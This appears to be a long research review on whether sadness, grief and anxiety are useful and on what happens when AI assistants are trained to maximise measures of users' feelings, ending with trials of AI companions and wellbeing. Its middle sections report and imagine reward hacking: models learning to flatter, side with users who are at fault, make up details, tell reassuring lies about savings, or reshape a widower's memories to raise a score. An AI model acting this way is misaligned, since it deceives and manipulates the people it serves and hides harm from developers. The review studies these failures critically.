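Andrews and Thomson (2009), in *The bright side of being blue*, argue that depression evolved to help people analyse complex problems, most of them social. A woman might discover, for example, that her business partner, who is also her sister's husband, is stealing from her. She goes over it for weeks, which psychologists call rumination. On this theory, she needs to do this thinking, and losing interest in food, sex and parties keeps her from being distracted. Hollon and colleagues conclude that therapy that helps people think through their problems should serve them better in the long run than drugs that only dull the distress.

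In *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* (2020), Sevcikova, Maslej and colleagues compared 85 depressed patients in a Czech hospital with 49 healthy people. As the hypothesis predicts, the patients had more and harder problems and thought more about their causes. But they didn't think more about solutions than the healthy group did, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Patients who thought more about solutions in the first week had a larger fall in symptoms by the fifth, but they were no more likely to recover, and their problems seemed no simpler to them. The larger fall in symptoms was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included a few unusual patients they had left out of the main analysis.

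Most clinical researchers regard rumination as part of depression. Li and Tang (2024), in *A systematic review of the effects of rumination-focused cognitive behavioral therapy*, call it a key risk factor for becoming and staying depressed. *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy* summarises earlier trials in which therapy aimed at rumination reduced depression at least as well as more general therapy did. If rumination solved people's problems, interrupting it should leave them worse off.

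Andrews and Thomson could answer that this therapy teaches people, among other things, to think in concrete terms rather than to stop thinking. The woman learns to ask what she will say to her brother-in-law on Monday instead of why people always betray her. That may just be better analysis. Both sides could then agree that some of her thinking is useful and disagree only about how much. *What's the Goal?* suggests why the useful share might be small. Someone may learn something the first time she goes over a painful event, but if she keeps returning to it in the hope of complete certainty, she eventually has nothing left to learn. An assistant could ask her whether the last hour of thinking had told her anything new.

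### Why people grieve

Grief can't bring a widower's wife back, so it can't be useful in the way fear of a lion is. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory, and the psychologist John Archer both saw grief as a by-product of attachment. Distress at separation makes children and partners search for each other, which is useful as long as the other is alive. The same distress follows a death, when the search can't succeed. On this view, grief is a painful kind of false alarm. Creatures that stopped searching after an hour would have grieved less, but they would also have lost partners and children who were only missing.

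In some of the animal research that Dashti and Goncalves review, the reaction to separation seems to depend on the particular bond. When researchers separate male prairie voles from their mates, the males investigate their partner's scent more, but not a stranger's. About 30% of males never bond with the female they live with, and those males don't search for her after separation. Infant bonnet macaques, which grow up among several "aunts", rarely become withdrawn when they lose their mothers. Infant pigtail macaques, whose mothers keep others away, usually do, and adoption by a familiar female doesn't help if they hadn't already bonded with her.

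Other theories propose functions specific to grief. The pain may teach people to prevent the next loss, which could help a mother who has other children but not a man whose wife died of an untreatable cancer. The withdrawal may give people time to revise hundreds of expectations that involved the dead person, such as who will be in the kitchen in the morning. Grief may also show possible friends and partners that someone forms strong attachments, or bring help from the friends and partners they already have. After a chimpanzee called Moni had a stillborn infant at a Dutch zoo, friendly contact from the others rose by 210% in a month, although she hadn't solicited it. This fits the idea that grief brings help, but it is a single case.

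The theories can be true together, since a by-product may later become useful. They differ on what a person would lose if the grief were eased. If grief is only a by-product, the widower could lose some of the pain without losing anything useful, though someone who thinks that grief fits his wife's death would still object. If grief brings help, other people need to see it, and a man who cries only to an assistant doesn't let them know that he needs company or a hot meal.

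### How people recover, and when they don't

If grief did something essential, people who grieved very little should have problems later. The psychologist George Bonanno tested this in 2002 with colleagues including Nesse. They had data on 205 people from before their husband or wife died and from 6 and 18 months afterwards. About 46% had few symptoms of depression at any point. Only about 11% became depressed and then recovered, which many clinicians had thought was the normal course. Around 16% became depressed and stayed so, 8% were depressed throughout, and 10% were depressed before the death and improved after it. The researchers found no sign of people who seemed well at first and broke down later.

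This counts against the idea that everyone must go through a long period of misery. It doesn't show that people can do without grief, because many of those with few symptoms still had pangs of longing. Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar argued in 2016 that the share of resilient people depends on technical assumptions, such as those about how much people within each group differ from one another. They found fewer resilient people when they loosened these assumptions. In a later study of bereaved Australians, only about 8% did well on all five measures, which included life satisfaction, mood and health. An assistant that followed only the widower's mood could miss the decline in his health.

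Psychiatrists distinguish ordinary from disordered grief, but their definitions differ. Under the American manual revised in 2022, adults qualify for a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder only if the death was at least a year ago. They must also have longed for the dead person, or been preoccupied with thoughts of them, nearly every day for the past month, and have at least three other symptoms, such as numbness or a sense that life has no meaning. The grief must cause serious distress or disability and go beyond what the person's culture expects. The World Health Organization's definition sets the minimum at six months, and neither definition includes a criterion for whether the grief is useful.

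The widower lost his wife two months ago, so he can't be diagnosed with the disorder yet, however bad he feels, but he could be diagnosed with depression. The 2013 edition of the American manual dropped a rule that had exempted recently bereaved people from that diagnosis. Hollon and colleagues recall that the change was controversial because almost anyone may grieve after such a loss.

Treating people for prolonged grief can increase their pain at first. In a therapy developed by the psychiatrist Katherine Shear, patients repeatedly describe the death and return to things they have been avoiding. In a 2005 trial, 51% of patients who had this therapy improved substantially, compared with 28% of those who had a standard therapy for depression. An assistant that steered people with prolonged grief away from talking about the death would be doing the opposite of what helped these patients.

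### Feelings that change with the situation

If these emotions are useful, they should be useful in particular situations and fade when the situation changes. Some research suggests that depressed people's emotions respond less to their situation. In 2008, Lauren Bylsma and colleagues combined 19 laboratory studies of how depressed people react to things such as films and pictures. Depressed people reacted less than others to both pleasant material (by about half a standard deviation) and unpleasant material (by about a quarter). On this evidence, depressed people have a low mood that changes little with their circumstances, rather than stronger sadness about sad things.

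But when Bylsma and colleagues later had people report their feelings several times a day in their daily lives, good events improved depressed people's moods more than other people's. Perhaps a visit from a friend matters to a depressed person in a way that a film clip doesn't, or perhaps those who feel worst have the most room to improve.

In a 2010 study by Karin Coifman and Bonanno, recently bereaved people whose emotions better matched whatever subject they were discussing tended to be less depressed later. This is the finding closest to the widower's case, and it suggests that weeping over the photographs and then enjoying his grandson's jokes is a better sign than feeling equally flat about both. It doesn't show that an assistant could protect him by making him weep, because flatness might be an early symptom of depression rather than a cause. Finding out would require a trial that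 changed people's emotional responsiveness.

### When it is safe to relieve a bad feeling

A capacity can be worth having even if most of the episodes it produces are useless. Nesse draws this conclusion himself, and argues that doctors can usually suppress pain, fever or anxiety safely, because the response is often stronger than the situation needs or because the body has other defences. But the exceptions can be serious. For example, codeine that stops a patient coughing after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Marks and Nesse (1994) warn in *Fear and Fitness* that a drug that abolished all anxiety could do harm as well as good. Nesse criticises both doctors who mistake a defence for the disease and those who would withhold treatment because they think every defence is useful.

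So the adviser has to judge whether a particular episode of emotion is useful. Suppose the widower is anxious about a tightness in his chest. The adviser would need to know roughly how likely it is to be serious, how much harm a delay could do, and how much money and effort a check would take. Even a 1 in 100 chance of a heart attack is worth an urgent call, so his anxiety is useful until he makes it. If a hospital examined him thoroughly that morning and found nothing, the same anxiety is much less useful.

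An assistant that helps the widower find out what is wrong with his chest also has a large advantage over one that tells him not to worry, even if he sleeps equally well after both. In the third row of Nesse's table, 89% of an animal's alarms are false. Making danger easier to recognise, as in the fourth row, cuts this to 65%, and the animal still misses fewer than 0.1% of real dangers. If the animal instead became harder to alarm, with no better information, it could also reach 65%, but on the same assumptions it would miss about 14% of real dangers.

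To help someone who is sad, an adviser would need to know whether the person's goal is still within reach, what else they could do, and whether more thinking is likely to help. To help someone who is grieving, the adviser would need to know how long ago the death was, whether the person still enjoys anything, whether they are eating and washing, and whether anyone else knows how they are. An AI assistant has only the information the person gives it, and a widower may not mention that he has stopped cooking.

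When the adviser can't tell whether a feeling is useful, Nesse's rule applies to its own mistakes. The widower loses an evening if it lets him cry when crying does him no good, but he may die if it distracts him from a symptom of heart disease. That favours leaving the feeling alone until somebody knows the cause. Over many months, though, the more dangerous mistake can be to always assume his sadness is useful, because untreated depression can also kill.

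Medical researchers test whether a bodily defence is useful by checking what happens when a drug blocks it. Doctors know from such studies that they shouldn't suppress diarrhoea in people infected with *Shigella* bacteria, and that bringing down a fever prolongs chickenpox only slightly. Nesse complains that many of these studies haven't been done, though they would be simple. Trials of anxiety treatments could test anxiety in the same way, by recording injuries and how quickly patients report new symptoms, as well as how anxious they feel. If treated patients were calmer and came to no more harm than untreated ones, most of the anxiety they had lost was probably useless.

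For grief, researchers could run the same kind of trial as for mood and flourishing, but with bereaved people, using one assistant that steers them towards pleasant subjects and another that follows their lead. For sadness, they could give people with failing projects either encouragement or frank information about their chances, and see two years later who had given up, who had succeeded and who regretted their choice. The trials of anxiety would need the most people, because serious accidents are rare. In the British study, accidents killed only 18 of 4,070 people in 12 years, so researchers would also have to count minor injuries and near misses.

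## What happens when an AI maximises a measure of feeling

Developers have already trained language models to make people feel better, though in most cases other language models played the people. These experiments show what a system learns when its reward is a score for feeling, and give some idea of what would happen if developers trained an assistant much harder on mood, emotional variety, fit or flourishing.

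### Training on a simulated user's feelings

The clearest example comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used one language model to play people with problems and trained another to comfort them. Each simulated user has a personality, a backstory and a hidden wish, such as wanting advice or wanting someone to listen. The training repeats four steps:

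1. The simulated user describes a problem, and the model in training replies.
2. The simulator works out how the reply would make this person feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
3. The simulated user answers in a way that suits the new score, and the conversation goes on until it reaches a set length or the score falls to zero.
4. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward, and training makes the kinds of reply that earned high rewards more likely.

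A conversation that makes the user cry but leaves them with a score of 80 gets the same reward, 0.8, as one that is pleasant throughout and ends at the same score. The reward therefore doesn't penalise crying if the user feels better by the end, but it also doesn't measure how they feel the next morning.

The training worked very well by its own measure. A small model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger Google model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the small model's mathematical ability barely declined. But by default the same language model played the users in both the training and the test, so the small model may partly have learned what raises that simulator's scores.

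Wang and colleagues knew that a model might raise the score without giving better support, which researchers call reward hacking. They argue that their score is hard to exploit because the simulator gives reasons for every change and the users want different things. They also checked that the gains didn't simply come from longer replies.

That check rules out only one shortcut. During training, the model praised users much more often and made more use of "deep empathy" strategies, including agreeing with the user's view. The standard simulated user could also respond well to general encouragement that didn't meet its hidden wish. Wang and colleagues built a stricter simulator, but models trained on it did worse, even when tested on it. A stricter simulator may give a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from.

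### Learning to take everyone's side

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe 24.6% of the 500 simulated users in their training set as seeking validation. Of these, 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault and 57 wanted praise for what they had done. The researchers retrained the same small model with different shares of validation-seeking users, from none to half, and then showed each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

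Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault, telling them they weren't in the wrong and naming nothing they had done wrong. Training without validation seekers left this share almost unchanged, but it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation seekers in the training set. The model could still tell posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with both.

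Asking for honesty made little difference. Among posters at fault who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, its support rose by 11 points, compared with 13 among those who didn't ask. Standard tests of flattery and emotional intelligence showed no clear change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the increase in support.

In another version, the model learned during training what each user wanted. It then sided with at least 96% of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the others. This suggests that letting users set the aim would protect those who want candour from flattery, but not those who want agreement.

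Zhang and colleagues tested mainly one small model with simulated users, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other models or real users. But the experiment does help isolate the cause, because rewarding good feelings made the model more agreeable only when some users felt better for being told they were right, as many real people do.

### Relative improvement and personal values

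A reward for feeling can also depend on how a reply scores against other replies to the same message. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a system called LUSTER that helps people find information and make bookings. It writes several replies to each message, and a simulated user reacts to each reply with a positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) emotion. Each reply's reward is its score minus the average score for those replies, divided by their standard deviation.

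Suppose a hotel is full, and three of four possible replies annoy the customer (−1) while the fourth leaves him neutral (0). The average score is −0.75, and the neutral reply earns a reward of 1.73 because it is 1.73 standard deviations above that average. Scoring replies relative to each other seems fairer than rewarding the user's mood itself, because it doesn't penalise the system for bad news it didn't cause. A reply to a bereaved man wouldn't have to make up for his wife's death, but the reply that left him least sad in his next message would still earn the highest reward.

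Training LUSTER on emotion alone raised the simulated users' average feeling from 0.34 to 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered the share of completed tasks from 54.7% to 49.0%. Its replies also left out or made up more details. As Feng and colleagues point out, a reply can please the user while containing false or incomplete information. Adding a second reward for completing the task raised success to 58.0% but removed most of the gain in feeling. But training a different language model on emotion alone slightly improved its task success, though it too made more errors.

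Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, tried to reward something deeper than mood. Their system chooses values that matter to the user, such as benevolence or self-direction, and is trained to favour replies after which a simulated user expresses more of those values. They did this partly because emotion-rating software scored a perfunctory "Thank you" at 0.758 for positivity, but scored a message from a user who admitted that change would be hard and seemed determined to try at only 0.583.

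Kim and colleagues also trained a version that reinforced positive emotion instead of values. Simulated users had nearly the same level of negative emotion after talking to either version (1.75 for values and 1.86 for emotion on a five-point scale). When another language model judged which conversations had done more for the user's values, each version won about half the time. The choice of target might matter less than it seems, at least with light training. The measures might also have been too crude to detect a difference, since the estimates of negative emotion correlated at only .345 with real people's own ratings. Kim and colleagues expected values to matter most in the long term, but they had no long-term data.

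### Why more training can make things worse

Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for levels off or falls. This can happen when a model writes several replies and sends the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the number of replies as a measure of optimisation pressure, because the more replies there are to choose from, the more extreme the top score tends to be.

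Suppose that one reply in 1,000 contains a flattering lie that scores higher than any honest reply. If the model picks the highest-scoring of 10 replies, there is a 1% chance that it picks a lie, and otherwise the user gets the best of 10 honest answers. With 1,000 replies the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The score keeps rising as the number of replies grows, but the user benefits at first and is then almost certain to be deceived. Training has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring replies more common.

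Scores for emotional support seem especially vulnerable to this, because support is easy to confuse with agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people consistently see more empathy in sycophantic replies. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, argues that when people reward affirmation, models stop distinguishing comfort from endorsement. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user already believes, so more capable models may not solve the problem.

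### Goods that the target leaves out

Maximising a measure can cause harm even if the measure contains no errors, because it may omit something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where people care about several goods, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an AI pursues a target that counts only some of them. They prove that if the AI keeps going until it can't raise the target any further, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the AI could reduce an omitted good a little, spend the freed resources on the target and score higher.

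Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety of content and the community's wellbeing, but the target counts only the first two. Total value is the sum of all four, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 for each of the first two and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. As it raises the first two, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, and designers who checked then would see an improvement. But the target can still rise, so the system continues until the first two are at about 7.1 and the others are at 0, which brings the total down to about 14.

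Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which total value must fall below any given level. Roughly, increasing any good must eventually become impossible or not worth what is given up for it, and at least one good omitted from the AI's measure must be able to fall very low. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that many goods can't fall that far. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the AI maximises only happiness. If both start at 3, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty runs out before the losses outweigh the gains.

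Neth proposes a different condition, which is that some good omitted from the target is above its minimum now, and any possible world with that good at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this condition holds, maximising the target eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Friendship might be such a good for the widower, if no improvement in his mood could make up for losing every friend. The result doesn't show how soon this would happen, and an assistant with little influence over his life might never get near that point.

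The proof also assumes that omitted goods always compete with the target, which may be false of friendship. If seeing his friends is the best way to lift the widower's mood, an assistant that maximises mood will send him to see them, and a hedonist could say that nothing has been left out. The danger begins when the assistant can cheer him up more reliably than his friends can, because every evening he spends with them then lowers the score.

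*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares setting goals for AI to the economic problem of setting incentives for an employee whose work the employer can't fully observe. Employers usually discover a bad incentive when somebody complains, but a user who feels better every night has little reason to complain, so a bad goal for the AI may go unnoticed.

### Four targets under pressure

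The cases below are invented, and they assume training strong enough to find whatever raises the score.

A woman loses her job and rates her mood each evening. An AI assistant could raise her ratings by helping her find work, or by telling her that her savings will last a year when they will last three months. If she believes this, her relief is real and her rating is accurate, so improving the measure wouldn't expose the lie.

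**Emotional variety.** The variety index ignores how often people feel anything, so an assistant could achieve the top score, 2.89 for 18 emotions, with a person who felt almost nothing or with one in constant turmoil. A man who feels only joy and contentment, equally often, scores 0.69. If the assistant made him feel shame, disgust and fear just as often, he would score 1.61. The index rises fastest when an emotion is new, so the assistant would gain most by making him feel emotions he never has. If shame rose from 0% to 1% of his emotional life, his score would increase nearly seven times as much as if it rose from 19% to 20%.

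The AI could also teach him more words for his feelings without changing the feelings themselves. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that names the emotions people show. The model's reward ignored synonyms, so extra words weren't penalised and gave it more chances to match the right answer. It began producing long lists of emotions, and the researchers had to add a penalty for length.

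An AI assistant could be scored on how well a person's emotions fit their situation. For example, a man is furious with his sister for missing their father's birthday, but her train had broken down, so his anger doesn't fit. The assistant could explain this and let him calm down, or it could suggest that she has always put herself first. If the scoring system has only his side of the story, the second response would also score well, because his anger would match his new view of her. A score based on the true facts would prevent this, but the assistant rarely has them. The assistant could also score well by avoiding difficult subjects and telling jokes all evening, since amusement fits a good joke.

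An assistant might be rewarded for raising a woman's flourishing score, which is the average of her monthly answers to ten questions about her life, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If it helps her make a close friend and her two answers about relationships rise by 3 points each, her average rises by 0.6. If it persuades her to look on the bright side and five answers rise by 2 points each, her average rises by 1. The second approach is quicker and produces a higher reward. The reward that Kim and colleagues used has a similar weakness because it counts the values people express, and people find it easier to talk about generosity than to act on it.

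The widower could fare badly under any of the four.

| Target | What the assistant might learn to do | What the score would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Change the subject when he mentions his wife | He no longer talks about her to anyone |
| Variety | Bring up an old quarrel and recommend a horror film, because he seldom reports anger or fear | He is upset for no good reason |
| Fit | Suggest that the marriage was less happy than he remembers, so that feeling little seems right | His memory of her is now false |
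| Flourishing | Remind him just before each survey that his roses give him purpose and his friends love him | He hasn't seen his friends for a month |

Gentler training might produce much the same assistant in each case, because listening to him and asking sensible questions would probably raise all four scores a little.

The four also differ in how much a perfect measure would help. A flourishing score that couldn't be coached would remove most of the problem in the last row, leaving the dispute over what to include and how to weigh it. A fit score with access to the facts would protect his memory of his wife, though it would still leave out his health and his friends. A perfect mood score would still reward some distractions, which a hedonist could accept. Variety is the worst of the four to maximise, because even a perfect score would reward the quarrel and the horror film, so the assistant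 could do harm without any cheating.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to cap the reward, so that the assistant gains nothing by raising the measure past a certain point. *Echo-N1* (2025), another project on empathetic conversation, found severe reward hacking when it trained a model on a single numerical score. Pass-or-fail rewards and rewards that compared replies with a reference answer were more robust.

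A limit can also apply to something unwanted. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for echoing the user's emotions, which applies only when the similarity in tone between message and reply exceeds 0.3. At a similarity of 0.8, the penalty would be 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.05. The proposal is theoretical, and a limit that suits everyone is hard to choose. A good reply to a man describing his wife's last week would be sad in tone, and the penalty would lower its score. If the assistant instead had to keep users' mood above a minimum of 5 out of 10, the widower might fall below it every night for months, and the assistant would keep trying to cheer him up.

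Using several measures at once makes it harder for an AI to raise one by sacrificing another, as LUSTER's second reward did. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of one positive reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and reward or penalise that behaviour separately. This requires more data about users and leads to more arguments about how much weight to give each measure. Neth adds that even a set of measures can omit something nobody knows how to measure.

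Measuring outcomes later would catch some shortcuts that an evening rating misses. Suppose the woman who lost her job would rate her mood at 6 every evening if the assistant kept reassuring her. With honest help, she would rate it at 4 for 40 evenings, then find work and rate it at 8. Reassurance has the higher total until the 80th evening, so developers who scored only the first two months would train the assistant to reassure her. But waiting longer, like measuring flourishing, slows training and makes it harder to tell what caused any change.

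Another approach is to stop the assistant from affecting anything the target omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this prevents over-optimisation in their model, but admit it is hard to protect a large set of things nobody has listed. An assistant that kept the widower's friendships, habits and plans as they were would also be no help to him, because they all have to change now that his wife is dead.

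Developers could instead treat the target as uncertain and keep revising it. In the same model, regular revision guarantees improvement if the AI wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and always works on the goods that currently matter most. Neth replies that developers who could measure all of that would hardly need a proxy. He thinks it is more realistic to stop when things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better target, though the harm may take a long time to show.

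An assistant may also be unsure, within a single conversation, whether the widower's mood or his understanding of his loss matters more. It could do what seems acceptable on both views, and ask him when they conflict. It shouldn't just average the two, because the average would be another fixed target to maximise. The drawbacks of asking are that he may not want to answer questions at that moment, and that training may teach the assistant to ask leading ones.

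### Emotional range as a check

Emotional range may be more useful as a warning sign than as a goal. Developers would check whether people's feelings still responded to events after months of using the assistant, but wouldn't reward it for making those feelings more varied. For the widower, they might ask whether he is still sad on his wife's birthday and pleased when his grandson rings. The variety index would be a poor check, because it falls in a month full of joy.

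If neither event moved him any more, the cause might be the assistant or depression, or he might be tired of the questions. The right response would be to ask him about it or suggest that he see a doctor, rather than to make him sad until the reading recovered. To test whether the assistant was responsible, developers could randomly give some users a version without the emotional training and see whether their feelings stayed more responsive. This would withhold the new version from people it might have helped.

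Developers must also keep the check out of the training. If they kept adjusting the assistant until it passed, they would still be making the check a target, only more slowly. If a version that dulls people's feelings had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions passed. Developers would need to retest a passing version on new users before trusting the result.

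## How current AI systems affect users' mood and lives

Most of the users in the training experiments were simulated, but real people have taken part in randomised trials of AI systems, some lasting several weeks. If the people who felt better after talking to an AI also lived better afterwards, the choice between mood and flourishing would matter less. In most of the trials, participants reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness is useful for comparing mood with flourishing because it is an unpleasant feeling that also reflects how someone's relationships are going.

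### Relief that doesn't build up

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing emotional relationship rather than for tasks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews research on companions, including experiments De Freitas ran with colleagues. In those experiments, talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to feel less lonely mainly because they felt heard.

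When people used an AI companion every day for a week, each session made them feel less lonely, but the benefits didn't accumulate. If a widower followed the same pattern, his loneliness might fall from 7 out of 10 to 5 during an evening's conversation and return to 7 by the next evening. A hedonist would count those better hours as a gain in the widower's wellbeing, even though the rest of his life would be unchanged.

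SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial led by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. Nearly 300 first-term university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

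De Freitas objects that the students had met their partners briefly beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. He adds that a fellow student may lead to other friends, which is more a possible explanation of the trial's result than a flaw in the trial. First-year students are also surrounded by people who want to make friends, and the widower isn't, so a stranger's texts might help him either less or more than they would help a student.

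The two sets of results may differ mainly because the researchers questioned users at different times. De Freitas and colleagues found relief right after a conversation, while Li and colleagues compared loneliness at the start and end of two weeks. A developer could conclude that companions work very well if it surveyed users after each chat, or that they do nothing if it waited two weeks. The physician Eric Topol told Axios, in *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), that short-term relief isn't the goal: "We're after durable benefits."

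De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness-focused AI companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing, and felt more connected to their university, compared with students who weren't assigned one. But the comparison group was given no other activity, so part of the benefit may have come from having any regular activity.

### Heavy use and confiding

MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT Research Collaboration: Affective Use and Emotional Wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Researchers varied features such as the chatbot's personality and whether people typed or spoke to it, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, and had less contact with other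 people.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers assigned people a type of chatbot, not an amount of use. Lonely people may have used it more. *Optimising for Flourishing* also points out that every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people were better or worse off with ChatGPT than without it.

The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. People who had to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than people who could discuss anything, but also tended to depend less on the chatbot. An assistant that encouraged a widower to talk about his wife might therefore make him feel a little worse but also less attached to it. Measuring only loneliness would miss the lower dependence.

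SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports on a paper that Yutong Zhang and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, which found that users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing. The link was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. Confiding between people, by contrast, usually brings them closer. Zhang called AI companionship a social snack, if not junk food. A 2025 preprint of the research drew on a survey of 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI and on conversations that 244 of them donated.

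The comparison with junk food implies that confiding in a companion chatbot does harm, which a survey can't establish. A man whose wife has just died would have low wellbeing and a lot to confide even if chatbots didn't exist. People with few friends may also turn to a companion because they are already unhappy.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. They sorted users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds felt that their need for care and belonging was better met, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. An assistant scored on how cared for its users felt would therefore score highest with people who might still be lonely. Because this was a single survey, it can't show what the bond had changed.

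### Nicer conversations, less satisfying friends

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, measured the immediate appeal of an AI and its later effects in the same people. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a version of an OpenAI model that agreed with users, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Over three weeks, people with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters such as relationships and habits.

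Users of the agreeable version felt better and more understood after their conversations than users of the other two. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied than users of the neutral version with their contact with other people. The difference was small, 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of the other users.

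The researchers think this happened because the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral version felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for users of the agreeable version. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with an agreeable AI led participants to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

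This is good evidence that an AI can please people without improving their lives, though it has limits. Satisfaction with other people was an exploratory measure, which makes a chance result more likely. The researchers chose situations in which users were considering something unwise and agreement could do harm, so everyday conversations may have less effect. Three weeks is too short to show whether people get used to the difference or start seeing less of their friends.

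When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. This is a problem for anyone who wants users to set the aim by choosing among styles of assistant. People chose after three short exchanges with each version, before they could have noticed any effect on their friendships.

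### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. About 84% of the users used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and few of their conversations were about relationships or feelings.

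People who gave up AI for two weeks were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also met more people in person (0.18) and felt they had more social support (0.10). Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely (0.16) and also felt more competent and more in control of their own choices (0.18 each), two of the needs in self-determination theory. The researchers found no clear effect on participants' emotional state at either point.

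This is probably because some of them had to ask other people for help. They described getting recipes from family and trying out ideas on colleagues. The widower, who first opened his assistant to ask about the boiler, might otherwise have asked a neighbour and stayed for tea. Nobody designed the assistant to replace the neighbour, and ratings of the conversation would not show that it had.

The effects were small, and 42% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks noticed little or no change in their social lives. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported what they expected to happen. More of the two-week group finished the study (86%, compared with 74%), perhaps because they earned a larger bonus. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

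Both this trial and the one by Ibrahim and colleagues found changes in people's relationships but none in their general mood. Developers who tracked only mood would have missed these changes. A hedonist could reply that loneliness is unpleasant, so a better measure of feeling would include it. Such a measure would detect the effect of giving up AI, but it might miss a friendship becoming slightly less satisfying.

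### Anthropic's survey of its own users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers a longer period. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 users of its Claude models in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked how satisfied they were with life, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves and how close they were to other people. It also compared their answers with records of their Claude use.

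How much people used Claude had little connection with their wellbeing, but those who used it more deliberately tended to report higher wellbeing. Between March and September, the average score for feeling capable fell from 4.21 to 4.12, while the other three measures hardly changed. These figures come from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026).

The largest drop was on a question about building new skills and knowledge, where scores fell by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24 but rose slightly among those over 55. In 535 interviews, a quarter of the youngest group said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. The skills people mentioned most were writing code by hand and thinking for themselves.

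The study had no comparison group of people who stopped using Claude or never started, so it can't show whether Claude made young people less capable. A student who finished university in June and was still looking for work in September might well feel that she was learning less, whether or not she used Claude. People who increased their use over the six months felt slightly more capable, but this doesn't rule out harm from Claude, because people who are doing well at work may take on more and therefore use it more.

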